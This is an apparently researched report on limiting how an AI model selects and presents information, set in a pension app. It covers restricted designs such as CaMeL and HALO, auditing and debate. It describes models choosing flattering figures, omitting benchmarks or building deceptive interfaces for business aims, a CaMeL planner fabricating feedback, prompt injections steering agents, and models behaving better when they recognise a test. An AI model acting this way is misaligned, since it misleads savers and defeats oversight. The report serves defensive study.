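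The timing of a prompt may matter too. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people inside the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a scale of 100. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Warmth towards the other party also changed more when measured in the feed (3.24 degrees) than afterwards (2.11). If savers respond similarly, a button marked "Add money to this fund" would work best right after a flattering panel, and a model that chooses when to show the button could exploit this.

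### Charts with correct data

A chart can mislead even when all its figures are correct. Suppose a bar chart compares the fund's 9% with the benchmark's 14%, but its axis starts at 8%. The fund's bar then covers one percentage point and the benchmark's covers six, so the benchmark seems to have done six times as well. If the axis runs from 0% to 100%, the two bars look almost the same. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) lists bars that are out of proportion to their values as a misleading technique, along with *cherry-picking*, or selective presentation of the data.

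Trusted software can prevent misleading axes by setting the axis itself. Cherry-picking is harder to prevent, because a well-drawn chart can still be used to support a false claim. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic et al., 2023) examined charts about COVID-19 on Twitter and found that breaking the rules of chart design was not the main way people misled others. Many misleading posts used accurate charts to support conclusions that didn't follow from the data.

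The pension fund's history allows this. The fund lost 4% over three years but gained 9% in the last one, so it must have fallen by about 12% in the first two:

0.96 / 1.09 ≈ 0.88.

A line chart that starts three years ago might show a steep fall and a partial recovery, while the same chart starting one year ago would show only the recovery. Both versions can have sensible axes and correct data, and the model decides which one readers see when it chooses the starting date.

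Automatic checks may miss such charts. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) introduces a collection of charts for testing software that detects misleading ones. The collection covers 12 ways of misleading, but leaves out charts that break no design rule and mislead only alongside a particular claim. Software that did well on it might still fail to flag the one-year chart, even if the saver had asked about the fund's long-term record.

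### Interfaces that models generate

Some developers have a model write the interface code, which gives the model much more control over presentation than a fixed set of views does. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined 15 types of online shopping components generated by language models. Over half contained at least one *deceptive design*, such as a feature that pressures or tricks people into a choice, even though the prompts hadn't asked for one.

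Prompts that mentioned ordinary business goals, such as larger orders or returning visitors, significantly increased the number of deceptive designs. No prompt that stressed the user's interests reduced the number by as much as the business prompts raised it. Newer models may do better, but a pension company that asks for a screen "that keeps customers invested" could get manipulative features without intending to.

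An interface catalogue limits this risk because staff can review every component before the model uses it. They also have to consider how the model might use each one. A countdown timer may be reasonable for a real trading deadline but manipulative beside a fund that is always available.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes deceptive interfaces from manipulation by a model in conversation. A model can't manipulate the saver in conversation if it writes nothing for them.

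### Do people notice when a security sign is missing?

A company could mark the parts of the screen that come from its database, so savers know which parts the model wrote. Proof-Carrying Numbers relies on readers treating a missing mark as a warning, but research on web browsers suggests that many won't.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary tasks on a banking website. They first removed the browser's usual signs that the connection was secure, and nobody withheld their password. The researchers then removed a picture that each customer had chosen earlier, which was supposed to prove that the site was genuine. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

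People also misunderstand signs they do see. The padlock in a browser's address bar meant that the connection was encrypted, and a fraudulent site could have one too. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11% of participants understood exactly what it meant. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023, partly because people thought it meant the website itself was trustworthy.

A badge beside a figure could cause the same confusion. Suppose the pension app displays "The fund gained 9% ✓, a strong result." The tick certifies only the 9%, but a saver might take it to cover the whole sentence, including the model's unjustified description of the result as "strong".

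### Citations that people rarely check

Citations work in a similar way, because readers can see that a source exists without knowing whether it supports the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links to relevant websites, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

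People trusted answers with citations more than those without, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust compared with none, but the direct comparison in the paper covers only answers whose citations people had checked. Trust in those with random citations averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

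Checking citations therefore seems to remove unjustified trust, although people who check may be more sceptical to begin with. People checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though hovering over a number showed the web address.

The experiment didn't test whether a badge on one figure makes readers believe the words around it, and nobody seems to have measured this directly. The SymGen study described earlier gives some reason for concern, since visible references made people more confident without making them better at finding errors.

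### Marks that help readers

Marking everything works better than marking only some things. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines. People then rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they would have otherwise, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. A second experiment measured whether people would share each headline. In that experiment, the problem disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because readers could then tell that an unmarked headline was unchecked.

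This supports using two badges, "verified" and "unverified", as the World Bank's chatbot does, rather than only one. A pension app could similarly label its panels "From the fund's records" and the model's sentences "Written by AI, not checked".

Labels beside individual items also seem to help more than a general notice. Epstein and colleagues placed a banner above their biased search results that said which candidate the ranking favoured. This cut the increase in votes for that candidate from 39.0% to 22.1%. When they also labelled every result with the candidate it favoured, the increase fell to 13.8%. People clicked more often on results further down the list and spent more time on them. The effect disappeared only when results alternated between the candidates.

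Those labels described the bias itself, which a pension app might not be able to detect. Labels that only disclose an interest may have less effect. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels didn't significantly change people's choices.

Layout can also show more clearly what a mark covers. A badge on a complete row, such as "1-year return: fund +9%, benchmark +14%", covers both a fact and the comparison needed to interpret it. The model's commentary can go in a separate area, as in Yeung's system, with its own label. Yeung didn't measure whether readers understood the difference, so a company would have to test that with its own customers.

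## What does the restriction cost in usefulness?

A saver who learns that the fund trailed its benchmark might ask why, and whether the fee is to blame. A model that writes freely can compare the returns, work out how much of the five-point gap a 1.4% fee could explain, and point out what can't be determined from the records. If the model can only open prepared panels, it can show the returns or the fee, but the saver has to do the analysis.

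Restricting the model has four drawbacks. Some requests match none of the permitted operations. Even when one does, the user loses the explanation and synthesis the model could have written. Staff have to build and maintain every view and template. If the design hides query results from the model, the model can't detect when a query returns nothing or doesn't answer the user's question.

Few designs have all four drawbacks in full. Text with references keeps most of the explanation, and a model that opens views can read their contents if the company trusts everything in its records.

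### Requests that nobody anticipated

*Coverage* is the share of users' requests that the permitted operations and views can answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare two ways of keeping the furniture shop's chatbot on topic. A classifier that rejects anything unrelated to furniture would wrongly refuse some customers but wouldn't limit the chatbot too much. The list of approved requests described earlier is stricter, because it also blocks harmless requests that nobody foresaw. These are expert judgements, and the researchers didn't measure how many customers each design would turn away.

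Adding views raises coverage, but each one helps less than the last. Suppose savers ask 1,000 kinds of question, each needs its own view, and the kth most common kind comes up in proportion to 1/k. If staff build views for the n most common kinds, coverage is

(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1000).

On this assumption, 50 views cover 60% of requests, 100 cover 69% and 200 cover 79%, so each doubling of the work adds about nine percentage points. Parameters reduce the work, since one performance view can serve every fund and period. But staff also have to maintain the views. If the company changes how it charges fees, they have to find and correct every view that mentions fees, in every language the app offers.

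An app can pass requests it doesn't cover to a person, which takes staff time and makes the user wait longer, or to a model that writes freely. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, chose the model in a 2024 prototype that it describes in *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development*. Software compared the meaning of each question with a set of examples. If someone asked about the privacy policy or the organisation's mission, the chatbot gave a prepared answer. For most other questions, a model wrote a reply based on the organisation's articles.

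In Consumer Reports' own tests, the software sorted about 85–90% of questions correctly. When it sorted one incorrectly, the user could get a prepared answer to a different question, or a model's version of the privacy policy. Partial restriction lets the system answer more questions, but its protection depends on correct sorting.

### Working without seeing the results

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that organises files on a computer. A user might ask it to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into one folder. If the model can only choose from fixed commands and never opens a file, it can't tell which documents concern tax. The researchers conclude that this design mostly loses the benefit of the model's fuzzy search, or searching by meaning instead of exact words. The design also leaves most of the work to whoever writes the commands.

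In the preferred design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. Ordinary software then moves the files marked yes. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself and end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect the other files. This makes fuzzy search possible again for any task that can be divided into one decision per file.

Another of their examples is an agent that answers business questions from databases, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. An unrestricted agent can run a query, see that the result covers only one of the products, and try again. A model that never sees the results can still write a single query and have software chart the answer, but it can't judge whether the data are sufficient. In the pension app, such a model might open a three-year chart for a fund that is only two years old and have no way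 of learning that the chart was blank.

An email and calendar assistant loses much less usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a plan made in advance to work for most of its tasks, because the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

### CaMeL: measuring the cost

CaMeL, a system from 2025, extends the dual-model pattern. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The program can call a quarantined model to process outside text. Special software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can enforce security policies, such as one that stops private data from reaching an unauthorised recipient.

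These rules control which actions the system takes and where data may go, but they don't prevent a model from writing the reply. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) includes a full run in which the program collects the tools' outputs and then asks a model to write a complete answer from them. A pension assistant built this way could still tell the saver that the fund gained 11%. A developer who wants protection against both problems could have the program end by opening a view.

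Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, with and without CaMeL, on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. Each task involved several agents working together, and another language model judged the results. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. An extended version that also protects the messages between agents lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

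On a separate security benchmark, prompt injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with the extended version. The strongest models gained little, since without this protection GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 fell for only 1.5%. Such models would benefit more only if they faced harder attacks than the benchmark's, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model tested.

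Most of the failures happened because the model had to finish its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step if it turns out to need one, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. In several runs, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for something similar, and the program continued anyway. The pension app would make the same mistake if it used the five-year return because the three-year figure was missing.

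A model that plans without seeing the data can also fabricate content. In another published run, a user asked the system to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. The planning model wrote the feedback into its program before the system had fetched either page. One recipient, Dora, read that the sender was "very impressed with the clean design". Apart from a planted attack, Dora's page contained only one sentence and an email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as a success because the system blocked the attack and sent the messages. A better plan would have had the quarantined model write the feedback after reading each page.

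The researchers measured the 21.6-point loss with security policies switched off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a related system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks involving the messaging service Slack without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 with policies on. Some tasks become impossible by definition under such policies, such as those that require an agent to read an untrusted file and take a sensitive action based on its contents.

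In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL also did worse than a rival, finishing 29 of 97 ordinary tasks compared with 59 for the system the paper introduces. However, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The rival's developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the test, so the results may understate its performance.

Newer systems try to preserve more usefulness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes one that completes about as many tasks as CaMeL without separating the planning model from the one that reads data. It blocked every attack except one, in which the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in the reviews of hotel A. The agent correctly booked hotel A but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. The security policy allowed this because the reviews were public. Data-flow rules can therefore work as intended and still let an outsider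 choose words that the user reads.

*Environment Steering* (2026) reports that policies controlling the flow of data raised average task success by 12.7% on one benchmark and 6.5% on another, probably because an agent that follows an injected instruction often fails to do what the user asked. The policies helped less with Kimi K2.5, which was already nearly perfect on the first benchmark, and they blocked some of its safe actions.

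### Scripted and generative therapy chatbots

Mental health chatbots offer some of the best evidence about what people lose when a model can't write its own replies, because researchers have tested both scripted and generative ones in trials. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that most publicly available mental health chatbots follow scripts written by psychotherapists. In several studies, users found scripted chatbots repetitive and unable to handle open-ended messages.

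Woebot, which launched in 2017, is the best-known scripted example. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* summarises its first trial, in which students used it for two weeks. Their depression scores improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than those of students who received only information, but anxiety didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

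Woebot's maker later compared a scripted version with one that used a language model. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to one of the two versions for two weeks in 2023.

| Measure | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | 23.5 | 24.0 |
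| Bond with the chatbot after two weeks | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Users' problems described back to them accurately | 98% | 69% |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The third row shows the script's weakness. In nearly a third of cases, users told the scripted version that it had misunderstood their problem, or didn't confirm that it had understood. Even so, users of the two versions were about equally satisfied and felt about equally close to the one they used. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, the company's own staff ran it, and it didn't report whether symptoms improved.

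The generative version also had restrictions. Software screened each message and reply, and the company's reviewers found that none of the 2,207 generated replies broke its safety rules, though four were undesirable. When a user mentioned being hungover, the chatbot suggested that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which a scripted chatbot would have said only if a writer had put it in the script.

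McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) measured symptoms in a larger trial, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They gave 540 adults either a generative app or a fixed digital workbook that taught the same material. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long. Anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. People who chose the app's guided conversations improved more, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. Most of the researchers worked for the app's maker, and the workbook was less interactive than a scripted chatbot, so the trial probably overstates how much less people would use a good scripted chatbot than the generative app.

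*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies. The table shows its estimates of how much each kind of chatbot improved symptoms relative to control groups, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Symptoms | Scripted chatbots | Chatbots using language models |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (-0.73 to 1.55) |
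| Anxiety | 0.15 (-0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (-0.33 to 1.76) |

The estimates for language models are higher, but so uncertain that these chatbots could be much better than scripted ones or harmful. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies in adolescents and young adults, found a similar pattern for depression. Its strongest and most reliable results came from retrieval-based chatbots, which typically pick the most suitable reply from a stored collection, much like a model that can select text but not write it.

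Company results without a control group can look far more impressive. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults who used a generative chatbot, and depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks. People often seek help when they feel unusually bad and then improve anyway, so this figure can't be compared with those in the table.

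The trials suggest that generated conversation helps a chatbot understand people and keeps them using it, but they haven't shown that it improves symptoms more than prepared material does. Woebot Health announced the retirement of its app in 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025), but that doesn't settle the question, because a company can close a product for many reasons besides its effectiveness.

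### Business software returns to fixed rules

In December 2025, The Information reported that executives at Salesforce, a large business software company, trusted language models less than they had a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the company was moving its Agentforce product towards simple rule-based automation because models behaved unpredictably and ignored some instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking and said it was being more deliberate about where it used the models.

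According to Salesforce's technical documentation, the model in the earlier version of Agentforce decided every step as it went, so the same request could lead to different actions. The newer version lets developers fix the order of steps for work such as approving a loan. "In industries like financial services or healthcare, 90% consistency is not okay," a Salesforce executive told the trade publication Salesforce Ben.

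Software can fix the steps an agent takes and still leave the wording to the model. In an example from Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine*, rules require a service agent to check a customer's membership and order history, and the model then writes the reply. Such an agent could follow every step correctly and still misstate the order's status.

Salesforce also describes a rule that went too far. Its own service agent had started to recommend competitors' software, so staff told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Staff replaced the rule with a broader instruction to serve the customer's interests while remembering that it represented Salesforce. This gave the model more discretion, which allowed it to help those customers again.

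Salesforce says that this way of developing agents is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Its accounts are good evidence of the problems its customers ran into, but they include no comparison of error rates or completed requests before and after the change.

### Writing freely and checking afterwards

A company can avoid most of these losses in usefulness by letting the model write freely and checking the output before anyone sees it. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. The system, HALO, was built by the software company FlowX.AI. It gives the model approved documents to work from, checks the output in several ways, and withholds an answer or refers it to a person if the evidence is too weak. They argue that no model will ever stop hallucinating entirely, so the surrounding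 system should catch the errors.

One of HALO's checks scores each extracted figure against its source. For an amount of money, the weights are:

- 0.30 if the exact figure appears in the source
- 0.40 if it appears beside the expected label
- 0.15 if it has the right format
- 0.15 if it falls within a plausible range

If the pension app used the same weights, a return of 9% would score 1 and the invented 11% would score 0.30. "Your fund returned 14%" would score 0.60, because 14% is in the source, but as the benchmark's return. The developer has to set the passing score above 0.60 to block that error, and a stricter threshold will also block more statements that give correct figures in different words from the source.

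Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of the check on 2,700 replies by older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. People had already marked hallucinations in 35% of the replies. The check caught 84% of those replies, but nearly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

They consider the check strong for replies written from structured records, where it caught 95% of those containing a hallucination. But the published figures imply that about 64% of all replies written from structured records contained a hallucination, and that the check flagged about 93% of all such replies. Flagging every reply would have scored slightly higher on F1 (0.78 compared with 0.776). On this evidence, the check was barely useful for the kind of text a pension app would produce.

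When the researchers withheld the lowest-scoring half of replies, the share of the remaining replies without hallucinations rose from 65% to 76%. Half of the users would then have received no answer, and about a quarter of the others would still have read something false or unsupported.

Asking another language model to judge each reply worked much better. Two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each gave a hallucinated reply a higher risk score than a sound one about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the matching check. Averaging the judge's score with the matching check's score didn't improve on the judge alone. A current model would also hallucinate less, so fewer errors would get past the judge. The paper's more impressive example, about an insurer, uses invented numbers, and nobody has published a test of the complete system.

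Checking can also make users wait. The Consumer Reports prototype took about 12 seconds to finish a reply, but people could start reading after a few seconds because the text appeared as the model wrote it. Software that judges a whole reply has to hold it back until the model has finished and the check is done. A renderer can fill in references as they arrive, and a prepared panel needs only a short command from the model. Răduță and colleagues give no figures for HALO's delay.

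| | Free text, checked afterwards | Text with references | Prepared views |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements that remain | Any that the checker misses | Wrong references, and false claims in the words around them | Errors in the source or the view itself |
| Coverage | Almost any request, except for answers the checker withholds | Almost any request, but only recorded or calculated figures | Only requests that staff prepared for |
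| Delay | The whole reply plus the check | Text can appear as the model writes it | Usually the shortest |

The first two designs work well together. References make the figures match the records, so the checker can be used mainly for words such as "strong", which references can't control.

### How the balance changes as models improve

Let e be the chance that a free-text reply still contains a false fact after checking, counting only errors that the restriction would have prevented, and let H be the harm that such an error does. Let u be the share of requests that the restricted design can't answer, and V the value of each lost answer. The restriction is worthwhile, ignoring the cost of building it, if

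e × H > u × V.

Suppose the restricted pension app can't answer 20% of requests and free text is wrong 1% of the time. The restriction then makes sense if a false fact does more than 20 times as much harm as a missing answer. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.1%, a false fact has to do more than 200 times as much harm. A false fee that leads someone to move a pension could be that harmful, but a wrong opening time for the company's office probably wouldn't be.

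The restriction also reduces usefulness less when models are better. A model that chooses well can handle a longer list of operations, so the company can raise coverage while opening the wrong view less often than it would with a weaker model. CaMeL also loses less usefulness with the strongest models, which is consistent with this. Better models therefore reduce both sides of the inequality, and the better design depends on which side falls faster.

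The average error rate also hides differences between kinds of error. Strong models rarely miscopy a figure from a short record, but they still make false claims about what they have done, and a prompt injection can make an otherwise accurate model write something false on purpose. Receipts and approval screens should therefore remain useful for longer than restrictions on ordinary explanations. Still, even a low error rate could justify using references for figures, because in the SymGen tests they had mixed but mostly small effects on the quality of GPT-4's text.

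### Matching the design to the task

Prepared views work well when users make only a few kinds of request and the records hold a definite answer, such as a balance, a fee or the status of an order. They also suit anything that moves money, because a mistake is far worse than an extra tap. The software should display stored passages for contract terms, refund rules and medical doses, where the exact wording matters.

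Text with references is better when people need help making sense of several figures. It would let the pension app explain how a fund can gain 9% in one year and still be down over three years, with every number coming from the database. A panel beside the explanation can show the benchmark, even if the text leaves it out.

Free text that is checked afterwards suits work where most sentences have no record to look up, such as summarising a long report or comparing the arguments in two proposals. The reader should be able to open the sources, and a person should review the result if much depends on it. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can act on them needs data-flow controls like CaMeL's, however it produces its replies.

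Some products need more than one of these. The therapy app in the trial by McFadyen and colleagues converses freely, but its software retrieves approved content when a user asks for specific therapeutic information and directs the user to support services when it detects signs of a crisis. The pension app could let its model explain the fund's performance in its own words, then switch to a fixed approval screen when the saver decides to sell.

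## What can limit the model's power over what is shown?

A model that can only open the pension app's panels can still answer "How is my fund doing?" with the 9% and leave out the benchmark. The company can write rules that make the software add the benchmark, let savers change what they see, or test whether the model's choices follow the company's interests. The company can also have a second model choose records that support the opposite conclusion.

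### Figures that must appear together

A *companion rule* lists the figures that have to accompany another figure. The model requests one item, and the renderer adds the rest before it draws anything. For the pension fund, the rules might be:

```
any return, fund or benchmark  ->  add all other returns and the annual fee
annual fee                     ->  add nothing
order of rows                  ->  1-year fund, 1-year benchmark, 3-year, 5-year, fee
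missing figure                 ->  keep its row and print "Not available"
```

Without these rules, a model that can show any of the five figures in any order can produce 325 different screens. With them, it can produce only two, the full table and the fee alone. This reduces its choice from 8.3 bits to 1 bit and prevents it from showing the 9% without the 14%. The last rule prevents a failed lookup from silently removing the benchmark.

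US financial regulation already contains companion rules. Under the Marketing Rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (*Investment Adviser Marketing*, Federal Register, 2021), an investment adviser who advertises a portfolio's performance must show its results for one, five and ten years with equal prominence. Each period must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end. If the portfolio has not existed for one of these periods, the adviser shows results for its whole life instead. An adviser who shows a return before fees must also show the return after fees, at least as prominently and for the same period.

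If the pension fund's 9% were a return before fees, this rule would require the after-fee return, about 7.5%, beside it. It would also require the five-year return of 2% and a ten-year figure, but not the fund's worst result, the 4% loss over three years, because three years isn't a prescribed period. The rule's specific conditions on performance don't mention a benchmark either. Its general ban on including or excluding results in a way that is not "fair and balanced" might cover both omissions. But fairness is hard for software to check, unlike the presence of a five-year figure, so the company would have to add the three-year return and the benchmark to its own list.

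Showing different periods would reveal the loss. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, operators of commodity pools (funds that trade futures and similar contracts) must present any required performance figures for the last five calendar years and the year to date. If the pension app showed each year separately, the saver would see that the fund fell by about 12% over the two years before its recent gain.

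The Marketing Rule's prescribed periods don't apply to private funds. An ordinary message to one person also usually doesn't count as an advertisement unless it contains hypothetical performance, meaning results that no real portfolio achieved. A model's reply to one saver might therefore fall outside the rule, even if the same model answers a million savers. A company that wants the protection should apply the companion rules to every reply.

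The SEC's staff have since relaxed some of the requirements. *Marketing Compliance* (2026) gives their current views, which have no legal force. Since March 2025, they have accepted a before-fee return for part of a portfolio without a matching after-fee figure, if the advertisement shows both figures for the whole portfolio at least as prominently. The two sets don't have to be on the same page. Separate pages may work in a printed brochure, but a saver using a phone may never open the second one, so an app should keep figures that belong together on one screen.

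### One definition for each term

A companion figure is useful only if the software calculates both figures the same way. The SEC's staff give the example of private funds that borrow to buy an asset and later collect investors' money to repay the loan. Suppose such a fund borrows £100 to buy an asset, collects £100 from investors a year later, and sells the asset for £121 a year after that. Before interest and fees, the return is 10% a year if counted from the purchase, but 21% a year if counted from the date the investors paid.

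An adviser could measure the return before fees from the date of the purchase and the return after fees from the date the investors paid. The return after fees might then look higher than the one before fees. In the staff's view, this violates the rule, because the two figures cover different periods and use different methods. The pension app can avoid such mismatches by using a single function to calculate every "return", as Wilger's team did for "overdue".

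Software can also test whether a list of funds is representative. Under the Marketing Rule, an adviser may leave out related portfolios only if doing so does not make the advertised results materially higher. A renderer could make the same comparison before it displays a model's selection. The best three of the 20 unskilled funds in the earlier example would fail this test, and the renderer could then show all 20.

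Such rules protect savers only from omissions that somebody foresaw. Each companion figure lengthens the screen, and savers may not read figures far down a long screen. The company might also write rules that favor itself, such as requiring only the periods in which its funds did well. Still, a fixed rule treats every saver alike, and a regulator can read it more easily than it can review the choices a model makes in each reply.

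### Controls and visible criteria

Savers who can change the view depend less on the model's first choice. The one-year panel could have buttons for the other periods and a link to the fund's standard page, which looks the same for everyone.

The software can also state how it ordered a list, provided the model chose a sorting rule instead of arranging the items itself. Suppose the model calls this operation:

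```
list_funds(sort_by = "return_1y", order = "highest_first")
```

The renderer can then print "All 20 funds, highest 1-year return first" above the list. If the model arranged the funds one by one, the renderer would have no rule to print, and any explanation the model wrote would be more unchecked text.

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets similar requirements for recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products an online platform shows. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms' terms and conditions to describe in plain language the main parameters of these systems, including the most significant criteria, and any options for changing those parameters. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't use *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict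 things about a person, such as their interests.

Platforms don't have to disclose every parameter or explain how they weight each one, the law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. They have also been slower to give users control than to publish explanations, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. Regulators can also examine what a system does. In November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed broke the law, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

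These rules were written for platforms, and probably don't cover a pension app that shows only its own company's records. Controls alone are also weak protection, because many people never change a default. The first screen therefore needs to include the companion figures, and the controls are mainly for savers who want to look further.

### Logging the alternatives

When a saver complains about a misleading screen, a stored copy shows only what the model chose. To judge the choice, staff also need to know what else it could have chosen:

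```
question         "How is my fund doing?"
views offered    6 (menu version 41)
model's choice   show_performance_1y
record           fund +9, -4, +2; benchmark +14; fee 1.4
screen           stored copy 88213
```

US investment advisers already have to keep much of this. The record-keeping rule published with the Marketing Rule in the Federal Register requires them to keep a copy of each advertisement and the documents needed to demonstrate how they calculated its returns. If an advertisement recommends a particular security without giving reasons, they must also keep a memorandum of the reasons. For an AI system, they would mainly need to add the list of views offered.

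Auditors can use this log to measure whether the model tends to pick flattering figures. For each reply, they subtract the average of the returns the model could have shown from the return it did show. Choosing the pension fund's one-year figure gives

9 − (9 − 4 + 2)/3 ≈ 6.7 percentage points.

A high average over many funds and questions suggests that the model favors flattering figures, but it may also arise innocently, because savers often ask about the past year and one-year returns are higher than most others after a good year in the markets. Auditors should therefore use questions that don't mention a period, and repeat the test with records from a bad year.

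### Changing the operator's interest

A more direct test changes only the company's financial interest. The auditors ask the model the same questions twice, with the same records and menu. They tell the model in its instructions that the company earns more when savers keep the fund in the first run, and when they switch in the second. The effect of the interest is the share of replies that leave out the benchmark in the first run minus the share in the second.

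Suppose an audit with 1,000 questions in each run finds that the model leaves out the benchmark 46% of the time when the company wants savers to stay and 40% when it wants them to switch. The six-point difference is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Auditors would need nearly 38,000 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. In an app with millions of users, a difference that small could still affect tens of thousands of people.

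Nobody seems to have published such an audit of a model that only selects prepared views. Salvi and colleagues used the same logic in their bookshop experiment when they assigned sponsorship to books at random.

The test can miss an interest that the model acquired in training. A model that learned to please customers, as in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, might pick flattering panels in both runs, so the difference would be zero. The comparison with the average available return could detect this, so auditors need both measures. A model might also recognise an artificial test and behave better than usual. Real questions from the log, with personal details removed, would make the test harder to recognise.

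### Two agents choosing pixels

An audit finds a bias only after savers have seen the screens. An opposing selector, which chooses from the same records with the opposite aim, could correct the screen itself.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent wins and which loses. The proposal relies on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper notes that any evidence the agents reveal has to be genuine, since debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. In the pension app, trusted software meets this condition by supplying the facts.

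One experiment used two agents that could choose evidence but not write anything. The evidence came from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both agents saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed, which they could not misreport. One agent tried to convince the judge of the correct digit, and the other of a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel from the pen strokes until the judge had six.

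The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand on random stroke pixels. With six random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The agents needed no training, because search software tested 10,000 possible continuations on the judge before each move.

In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was shown, and the judge compared only the two named digits. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted the liar as the winner if any of them fooled the judge. The honest agent still won on 88.9% of images. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. It could change its lie as the pixels appeared, and the honest agent's win rate fell to 74.4%.

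| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest agent wins, liar may adapt | Honest agent wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Part of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% comes from narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two, rather than from better pixels. The 74.4% figure is a fairer comparison with 59.4% because the judge again considered all ten digits.

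The gap between the last two columns shows why the software should fix the question, and the claim each side defends, before either side selects anything. If the question is "Is my fund doing well?", a selector that favours the fund can switch from last year's gain to the five-year gain, and then to a low fee if there is one. It can't do this if the question is "Did my fund beat its benchmark last year?"

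The honest agent also did better when it had the last move. When the liar could adapt and the judge saw six pixels, the honest agent won 81.5% of the time if it moved second and 67.4% if it moved first. With four pixels, it won only 51.0% of the time moving first, barely more than the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

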